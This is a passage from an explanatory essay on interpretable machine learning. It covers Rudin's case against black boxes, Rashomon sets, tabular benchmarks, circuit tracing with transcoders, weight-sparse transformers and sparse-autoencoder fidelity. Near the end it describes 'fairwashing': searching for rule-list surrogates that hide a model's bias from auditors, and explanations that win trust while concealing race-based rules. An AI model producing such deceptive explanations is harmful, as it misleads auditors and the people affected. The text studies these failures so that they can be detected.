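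Rudin's point that a model can match the black box's outputs for different reasons is harder to answer. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If risk falls steeply with age among the young and slowly afterwards, a linear model can't reproduce that curve, and its race term could account for part of the difference. Checking whether the two models' outputs agree wouldn't reveal this mistake.

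Crook and colleagues accept this worry for methods that only query a black box, but not for those that use its internal structure. They cite a test of image explanations that Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed, so researchers can weed out at least some unfaithful methods. They also argue that an incomplete explanation may be enough to expose a fault, for example by showing that a classifier relied on an irrelevant part of the picture. That helps a developer more than it helps an applicant who was refused and wants to know why.

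### Rashomon sets

Even if explanations are often wrong, a bank may not want to give up its black box if every interpretable model predicts much worse. Rudin's most important claim is therefore that accurate simple models often exist. She supports it with the Rashomon effect, which is that models relying on different features or structures can predict almost equally well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who described it in 2001 and named it after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

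The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{\,h\in H:\;\text{accuracy}(h)\ge \text{accuracy}(h^{*})-\varepsilon\,\}$$

*H* is the collection of models under consideration, *h*\* is the most accurate of them, and *ε* is how much accuracy the bank is willing to lose. If the black box is the most accurate model at 90% and *ε* is one percentage point, every model that is at least 89% accurate belongs to the set.

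Rudin argues that more than one model usually fits a limited amount of data about equally well. Very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data, which suggests that the set of such models is large and varied. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

The more good models the data allow, the more likely it is that at least one is a small tree. As a rough example, suppose the bank can build 10,000 different small trees, and each has an independent chance of one in 100,000 of reaching 89%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If the data allow many more good models, so that each tree's chance is one in 1,000, at least one is almost certain to succeed.

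But the trees' chances aren't really independent. If defaults follow a pattern that small trees can't express, they all fail together. As an extreme case, suppose the records consist of ten yes-or-no answers, with all combinations equally common, and an applicant defaults exactly when the number of yeses is odd. Any leaf that tests fewer than all ten answers contains as many defaulters as repayers, so every tree with eight leaves is right only half the time. Many neural networks with different weights could learn the pattern, so the Rashomon set could be large and still not contain one small tree. (It would contain the sentence "count the yeses", so the result also depends on what kinds of readable model the bank considers.)

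Crook and colleagues object that Rudin gives no rigorous argument that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. They add that even if a simple, accurate model exists, finding it may take too long, because finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

Search time seems to be the lesser problem for small models. CORELS, an algorithm Rudin helped develop, took under a minute to find the best rule list for a data set on repeat arrests and prove that it was the best. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* also reports that better algorithms and hardware have made general solvers for one common class of such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

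A large Rashomon set also means that who gets a loan can depend partly on which model the bank chooses. Two models that are both 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 200 of the 1,000 applicants if they make entirely different mistakes. Rudin sees this freedom to choose as an advantage because experts can pick the tree that makes the most sense to them, but a rejected applicant may object if an equally accurate tree would have approved the loan.

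### Comparisons with older black boxes

The rule list that CORELS found predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list's true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida, are similar to those of COMPAS.

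This comparison doesn't test a simple model against a complex learned one, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin believes COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The result suggests that the courts gained no accuracy from using a secret formula with 130 inputs. However, Rudin cites other studies of repeat offending in which interpretable models did about as well as standard machine learning.

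Rudin's credit example is closer to the bank's problem. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data. Her group's additive model, which sums separate contributions from the features, won a prize.

These are single cases, and an advocate of interpretable models chose them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a broader study, in which researchers compared the two kinds of model on nearly 100 benchmark data sets. On almost 70% of them, the interpretable model was no less accurate. On the rest, it was less accurate, but these percentages don't show by how much. The article also mentions an earlier interpretable model of loan defaults that was just under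 1% less accurate than its black-box equivalent. If that means percentage points, the bank would make nearly ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants.

The article adds that simple models tend to do well on noisy data, where a complex model has less room to pull ahead.

Rudin also warns that reviewers often reject papers that find little difference between methods, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and competing methods badly. Benchmarks that rank many methods on the same data sets reduce this problem but don't remove it.

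### Comparisons with tabular foundation models

When Rudin wrote, the usual black box for tables of data was an ensemble of boosted decision trees, and she suggested using its accuracy as the reference point for the Rashomon set. The best results now come from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. The bank supplies its past loans and a new applicant's record, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. Even the small model described in *TabAbax* (2026) has about 29 million parameters. Its predictions also depend on the past records it receives, so mislabelled loans can make them worse without warning.

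The strongest readable competitor on many tables is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists among the interpretable models available to lenders. It is a generalised additive model of the form

$$\text{score}(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j s_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} s_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each *s<sub>j</sub>* is a curve that shows how one feature, such as debts, changes the score. Each *s<sub>jk</sub>* is a two-way chart for a selected pair of features. A person can inspect every curve and chart, although this takes a while with 50 features.

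The TabArena benchmark ranks methods on 51 data sets. The table shows part of its October 2026 leaderboard of 99 methods, as *TabAbax* reproduces it. The last two columns show how much lower the error of each data set's best method was, on average.

| Method | Elo rating | Classification: best method's error is lower by | Regression: best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
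| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 988 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The last three methods are ensembles of several tuned models. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, has a rating of 1,220.

Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on another foundation model, a method with a 400-point lead is expected to win on 91% of data sets. By the same formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of data sets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%.

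A method can win nearly every time by a tiny margin, so the error columns matter more to the bank. Based on those columns, the EBM's error is roughly 4% higher than LightGBM's on classification and 7% higher on regression, and about a fifth higher than Kumo-Tabular's on both. These figures are approximate because they come from averages. For two-class problems, TabArena's error is 1 minus the AUC, not the share of wrong decisions. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random repayer. If Kumo-Tabular had an AUC of 0.90 and the EBM's error were a fifth higher, the EBM's AUC would be 0.88.

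Rudin's claim therefore holds fairly well against boosted trees, since an additive model loses little accuracy on average. Plain linear models lose far more. But the best methods now outperform LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, by more than they did in 2025. On the first leaderboard, in *TabArena* (2025), LightGBM ranked third, and the best method's error was on average 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. By October 2026, LightGBM had fallen to 25th and the figure had risen to 17.1%. Part of that rise is due to the growing number of methods, since the best of a longer list is harder to match. The order at the top also keeps changing. On a leaderboard with 109 entries in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a version of LimiX-2, another foundation model, ranks first.

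Two other papers measure the gap between foundation models and boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for foundation models, puts their accuracy at 85% to 88%, typically two to four points above boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for foundation models and 0.828 for boosted trees on 49 classification data sets, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference. For the bank, a gain of two to four points would mean 20 to 40 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. A readable model may have to close a slightly larger gap.

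The foundation model TabPFN-3 seems to outperform boosted trees consistently in lending. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), it had a higher AUC than CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 data sets about defaults. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), it did worse than XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on two large collections of intensive-care records. TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on MIMIC, and 0.759 to 0.792 on eICU.

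A study from 2023 or earlier can't show how often a readable model would match these newer black boxes, so the figure of almost 70% is probably too high for a bank that could use one of them. The bank can check this on its own loans by comparing a readable model with a foundation model. Rudin accepts using black boxes this way, to find out what accuracy is possible before building a readable model.

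### Images and text

A good interpretable model is harder to build when the inputs are pixels or words. Crook and colleagues argue that such data contain "hidden patterns", complex combinations of inputs that predict well but that nobody can write down as features. For example, a person can easily recognise a face without being able to say which arrangement of pixels makes it one. Researchers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand before deep learning outperformed models built on them.

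Rudin proposes changing the network. She describes one that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the weighted similarities to make its prediction, so they are part of the computation rather than a later guess about it. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But the network still learns what counts as similar, and a reader who sees two matched heads doesn't learn which shared property made them match. Sparse language models are a comparable attempt for text.

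In medicine, some people would accept an opaque model if it helps patients more. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that transparent models can't adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average. Supporters of this view directly disagree with Rudin about values only where the black box predicts better. She writes that she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

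### Counting development time

Crook and colleagues think that both sides frame the trade-off badly. They say the usual claim is that on *some* real-world tasks, making a model perform better necessarily makes it less explainable. A readable model that loses no performance on 70% of data sets doesn't refute that claim, because the trade-off might still hold on the other 30%.

They propose adding development time as a factor. In a fixed time, a developer may have to give up some performance for explainability, but with more time, both can improve. They also want a fair comparison of simple models and black boxes. Rudin recommends careful, repeated work on the data to make a simple model accurate, but doesn't consider how well a team could explain a black box with the same effort.

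Her own experience shows how much that work can matter. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were simple, though a black box trained on the corrected data might also have performed well.

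To choose between projects, Crook and colleagues suggest adding up the downsides of each over time. Suppose the bank gets 1,000 applicants a month. It could keep the black box, with a surrogate whose fidelity is 94%, or switch now to a readable model that is 87% accurate and that its staff can improve steadily to 90% over six months. Over those six months, switching would cause about 90 extra wrong decisions, while keeping the black box would leave about 360 applicants with an explanation that contradicts their decision, and 60 more every month afterwards. If the readable model never got beyond 87%, switching would instead cause 30 extra wrong decisions every month. The better choice depends on how likely the improvement is, which nobody knows at the start.

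Regulators would face the same uncertainty under Rudin's proposals. Her stronger proposal would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a requirement that the organisation prove no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. An exact solver could prove that no decision tree with eight leaves gets above 87% accuracy on last year's loans, but it could not prove the same for every other kind of interpretable model. Her weaker proposal, that organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, needs no such proof and would also show customers how much accuracy the black box adds.

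### Dividing cases between rules and a black box

The bank can use a hybrid model, in which a short set of rules decides the cases it covers and the black box decides the rest. Applicants covered by the rules get the actual reason for their decision, and only the others depend on a surrogate for an explanation.

The cost depends on how well each model does on the cases that move:

$$\text{accuracy}(\text{hybrid})-\text{accuracy}(f)=c\,\big(a_{\text{rules}}-a_{f}\big)$$

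Here *c* is the share of applicants the rules cover, and the two accuracies are for those applicants only. The rules can change the result only where they disagree with the black box, so overall accuracy can't change by more than *c*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rule precision.

For example, each of the three nested rules from the section on coverage refuses everyone it covers, and the black box decides the other cases.

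| Rule | Applicants it decides | Total refusals | Refusals with an exact reason | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 15% | 226 | 66% | −0.6 to +0.6 |
| Middle | 20% | 244 | 82% | −2.4 to +2.4 |
| Wide | 30% | 316 | 95% | −9.6 to −1.6 |

The wide rule must reduce accuracy, because it refuses 96 people the black box would approve, and the black box missed only 40 defaults in total. At least 56 of the new refusals are therefore mistakes. The narrow rule adds at most six mistakes per 1,000 applicants and gives an exact reason for two-thirds of refusals.

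The narrow rule was a less faithful surrogate than the middle one because it missed 76 flagged applicants. Those omissions do no harm in a hybrid system, where the black box still handles the people the rule leaves out, so the rule's precision matters more than its overall fidelity.

The share of cases that the rules decide can be a misleading measure of transparency. Suppose another rule approves 600 applicants, of whom the black box would approve 597. The bank could then say that readable rules make 60% of its decisions and lose at most 0.3 points of accuracy. But the rule only approves applicants, so it would not explain any denials, and INSEAD Knowledge notes that US law requires lenders to explain why they have denied credit. The black box would also still decide all the close calls, where applicants have most reason to ask for an explanation.

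## Surrogates and interpretable versions of language models

A bank can replace a black-box model with a short list of rules, but no known list of that kind can write an essay or a computer program. Researchers who want to understand a language model therefore rarely look for a simple copy of the whole model. Some fit surrogates to parts of it, while others train a new language model whose internal connections are easier to read.

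A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Most layers contain an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately with thousands of artificial neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so examining them one at a time explains little. One proposed reason is that the model has more concepts than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

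### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations at one place in the network as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the standard version described by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an encoder *E* turns the activations *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero. A decoder *D* then turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*. Training minimises the average of

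$$\lVert h-D(z)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,\qquad z=E(h)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a size penalty, like the one for surrogate trees, that keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Researchers call each entry a feature and label it by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature might respond to investment banks and another to river banks.

An SAE reconstructs activations without showing how the network computed them. A transcoder is closer to the surrogates in earlier sections because it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a layer of sparse features in between. The MLP is the black box *f*, and the transcoder is the surrogate *g*.

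### Scoring a copy of one part

The simplest fidelity score is the reconstruction error, usually as a share of the variance in the activations (1 − *R*²). Researchers also splice the copy into the network in place of the original part, run the remaining layers and measure what happens to the predictions. A common score for this test is loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

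*L* is the average cross-entropy loss on the next token, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. The baseline *L*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss after setting the activations to zero, as in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original network, 10.0 with the activations set to zero, and 3.2 with the copy. Loss recovered is then 97%, but the 0.2 increase in loss means that the network typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability than before. Setting activations to zero can do so much damage that even a mediocre copy scores well.

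Strictly, loss recovered compares the two networks' accuracy, because it scores both against the actual next token. A copy could avoid some of the network's mistakes, make new ones and still recover 100% of the loss. KL divergence and agreement on the most likely next token measure fidelity directly.

A low reconstruction error doesn't determine which information survives. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two copies with the same error and sparsity can each preserve something the other loses. For example, one might blur the signal for the language of a text and the other the signal for an open quotation mark, which would damage different predictions.

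The two kinds of score can rank methods in opposite orders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested transcoders against a much cruder copy of the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. To make this copy, they kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained a linear map to correct the result. The copy had a lower KL divergence from the original model than the transcoders did, but a much higher reconstruction error. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison may favour the cruder copy somewhat, because its linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only to reduce reconstruction error.

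### Anthropic's replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced every MLP in a language model at once. They applied the method to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output at layer *ℓ* is

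$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

where *a*<sup>ℓ′</sup> contains the feature values at layer *ℓ′* and the matrices *W* hold their learned contributions. The replacement model puts *ŷ* in place of each MLP's output and leaves the attention blocks as they were.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

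The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. Because the original was right in every test case, the replacement's agreement with it equals its accuracy, and the test can't show whether the replacement reproduces the original's mistakes.

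An error of 11.5% can cause so much disagreement because errors build up from layer to layer. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations changed by errors in earlier layers. Bewley's surrogate drivers had the same problem when they steered the car into states the black box never visited.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (May 2026) reported much higher agreement, 98.7%, for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tested on prompts from the paper's own memory tasks. Because the model, the kind of transcoder and the prompts were all different, the two percentages don't show which replacement is better.

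### What the error terms do

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model. They run the original model and record the error *e* = *y* − *ŷ* at every layer and token, where *y* is the MLP's real output. They then add each error back:

$$\hat y^{\ell}+e^{\ell}=\hat y^{\ell}+(y^{\ell}-\hat y^{\ell})=y^{\ell}$$

They also freeze the attention patterns (which tokens receive information from which others) and the scaling factors that the original model used on that prompt. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

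This perfect match is no evidence that the features are good. If the transcoder had no features, *ŷ* would be zero, *e* would equal *y*, and the outputs would still match. Restoring the errors raises output fidelity to 100% without changing the explained part.

The corrections are still useful because they let researchers examine the features under the conditions of the original computation, without accumulated errors. With attention and scaling frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as a graph. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote their first letters to the answer.

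Error terms appear in the graph as nodes that send contributions but receive none, so nobody can trace where their content came from. The graph therefore shows how much of the output remains unexplained. Let *A* contain the absolute strength of each connection, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The total influence along paths of every length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

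The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42.

On one of the example prompts, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Adding error terms makes both versions match the original output perfectly, but 39% of the influence begins at unexplained errors with the cross-layer transcoder and 63% with the separate transcoders.

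In some cases, the errors hide nearly all of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". Attention probably went to that word because it followed the previous "Aunt", but the graph omits this step, which is the interesting part of the computation.

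Even the explained part may describe steps that the original model doesn't take. To test this kind of internal faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original and local replacement models, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The mismatch grew over later layers and was somewhat worse for larger transcoders, although these reconstructed the activations better.

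The full graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from sources other than errors and pruned nodes. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. Surrogate trees have the same trade-off between complexity and fidelity.

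### Training a language model to be readable

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the other approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A weight is the strength of a connection, so each neuron in these models has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

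They measured readability on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task, with size measured by the number of connections. It froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation and required a task loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer.

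Circuits in a weight-sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model with the same loss on its training distribution. Removing a task's circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

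Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a mistake. The model detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on ordinary lists, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict such a specific failure.

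Readability has a cost, which depends on what the designer holds fixed:

| Change to the model | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-zero weights, same total number of weights | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number non-zero | Better | Smaller |

The second row means that larger models have a better trade-off between capability and circuit size. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has fewer connections per neuron and more ways to arrange them. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

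The circuits are also incomplete. Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which play no role in the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

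Later work has strengthened the case for readability but has not removed the limit on size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) still used a model with five layers and a width of 256, on a data set of simple children's stories.

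Making only the attention patterns sparse takes less computation. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 project that fine-tuned an existing language model so that each attention head used only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original's, and graphs like Anthropic's became simpler. Such designs can fail, however. A 2022 method made the most active neurons suppress the others, which left more neurons with a single clear meaning. But the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts at low strength, and a later scaling step could amplify those mixtures again.

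Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model as a surrogate to explain a dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond, using learned "bridges" that translate between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, which involved colons.

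### Whether better fidelity makes features more useful

When Ameisen and colleagues made their transcoders larger and trained them for longer, reconstruction errors fell and features also scored higher on two measures of interpretability, both based on a language model's judgements.

But larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, and features seemed to get less general as the transcoder grew. In a related problem, absorption, a specific feature takes over cases from a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with "s" that is inactive on "short" because "short" has its own feature. Such a feature can be right whenever it is active and still miss many of the cases its label describes, like a precise rule with low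 coverage.

*SAEBench*, a set of tests published in March 2025, found that Matryoshka SAEs, which organise their features in a hierarchy from general to specific, were much better at separating different concepts but had slightly lower fidelity, measured by reconstruction. A researcher who chose by fidelity alone would have rejected this more useful design.

A dictionary that has learned very little can also score well on fidelity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. When spliced into the network, these SAEs did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on cross-entropy and KL divergence. SAEs whose decoders could move only slightly from their random starting values closely matched standard trained SAEs, and sometimes beat them. A small change in the network's loss is therefore weak evidence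 that a dictionary's entries match concepts the model uses.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (March 2026) found a similar gap in medical image models. Reconstructions from a baseline with random weights had an *R*² of 0.59 to 0.92, comparable to those from the trained models, but classifiers using the baseline's features had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65. The original activations gave 0.91, and the best sparse features from the trained models kept 90% to 93% of that performance. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well even when they contain little useful information.

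Simpler tools often match or outperform even properly trained features. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that SAEs did no better than logistic regression on 113 binary classification tasks. They extended the test to eight transcoders, and the MLP's neurons did at least as well as the transcoder in every model. Barez and colleagues report that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform SAEs at detecting known concepts and steering a model's behaviour.

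These tests can underrate sparse features too. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for single neurons and transcoder features that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. The neurons scored well, with an average AUC of 0.988. But when the researchers checked the text that activated each selected unit most strongly, the transcoder features had responded to the right phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, and the neurons for almost none. The transcoders had features for these phrases that the neurons lacked, but the classification scores barely reflected this difference.

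Sparse autoencoder benchmarks are hard to check because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six of them on a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features. It warns that a noisy benchmark can lead researchers to pursue changes that only look like improvements.

Which sparse features training finds also depends heavily on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 of the 32,000 features in a small transcoder had a close match in a second training run, and more than three-quarters of those were near-copies of single neurons. In a transcoder with a million features, only 22,000, or about 2%, had a close match.

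Two dictionaries can be similarly faithful to the same model but describe it in different terms, much as two equally accurate models can rely on different features. A feature's label is safer to trust if the feature recurs across training runs and if changing it in the original model has the predicted effect.

A supervised classifier is usually better than sparse features for detecting a known concept with labelled examples, such as requests for malware. Sparse features are more useful when researchers don't yet know which concepts to look for, and so can't label examples of them.

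## How faithful explanations can still mislead people

Most of the scores described so far compare one model with another. But people read explanations to make decisions, such as whether to deploy a black box or contest a refused loan. A surrogate with high fidelity can still lead them to the wrong decision.

### Stand-in features

A surrogate can leave out a feature that the black box uses if other features carry the same information. Suppose the bank's black box uses applicants' ethnicity, and most members of one ethnic group live in a few postcodes. A surrogate that uses postcodes instead can make nearly the same predictions without including ethnicity in its rules.

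*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation can mislead people even at 100% fidelity. In the paper's example, two features always have the same value. The black box uses one that people would object to and the surrogate uses the other, yet the two models agree on every case that can occur.

The stand-in doesn't have to be perfect. Take the closest imitation of the black box that avoids the forbidden feature, with no limit on its complexity, and let *ε<sub>R</sub>* be the share of cases on which it disagrees with the original. Let *ε<sub>A</sub>* be the fidelity that a surrogate of this second model loses by avoiding the forbidden feature too. The resulting surrogate, *g*<sub>+</sub>, then satisfies

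$$1-\text{fidelity}(g_+,f)\;\le\;1-\text{fidelity}(g^*,f)+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A$$

where *g*\* is the most faithful surrogate without any restriction. If *g*\* has a fidelity of 94% and both losses are one percentage point, the bank can find an acceptable-looking surrogate with a fidelity of at least 91%.

To see whether such surrogates fool people, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a rule-based model that had separate rules for African American defendants and ignored both of the features the students most wanted. They treated this model as the black box and fitted three surrogates to it.

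Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's own rules or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses the wanted features | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
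| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the jump from about 10% to 70% or more is too large to dismiss as chance. It happened even though the researchers had told the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

A surrogate that matches 98% of the model's outputs labels nearly the same people as risky, so anyone who compared its predictions by race would see most of any large difference in outcomes. But the students couldn't see that the model applied different rules to defendants of different races.

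### Surrogates chosen to look fair

A surrogate can also fail to show unequal outcomes. Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 applicants belong to a minority. The black box refuses 60 of them (30%) and 160 of the other 800 (20%). A surrogate that approved 20 of those 60 and copied the black box on everyone else would refuse 20% of each group, and its fidelity would still be 98%.

If the smaller group makes up a share *π* of all applicants, the difference between the two groups' refusal rates can be at most (1 − fidelity)/*π* larger or smaller in the surrogate than in the model. If that group is 20% of applicants and fidelity is 94%, the surrogate's difference can differ from the model's by up to 30 percentage points.

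Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company that expects an audit could search for such a surrogate. They use "fairwashing" for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their algorithm, LaundryML, adapts CORELS, the rule-list method that Rudin helped develop, to minimise

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{disagreement}+\beta\,\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

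*K* is the number of rules, and unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The algorithm produced 50 candidate rule lists for each of 12 settings of *β* and *λ*. The researchers kept the candidates that were at most half as unfair as the black-box random forest, then picked the most faithful one.

| Data | Black box's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
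|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Repeat offending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The result on repeat offending is weak, because an auditor who asked for the fidelity would learn that the list's predictions differ from the forest's in a quarter of cases. The 90.8% fidelity on the income data is also less impressive than it looks, because most people in that data have low incomes. A list that predicted a low income for everyone would probably match the forest in most cases, without any unfairness. But the chosen list also passed a separate check, in which the researchers ranked features by their influence on the predictions. Gender came second for the forest and last for the list.

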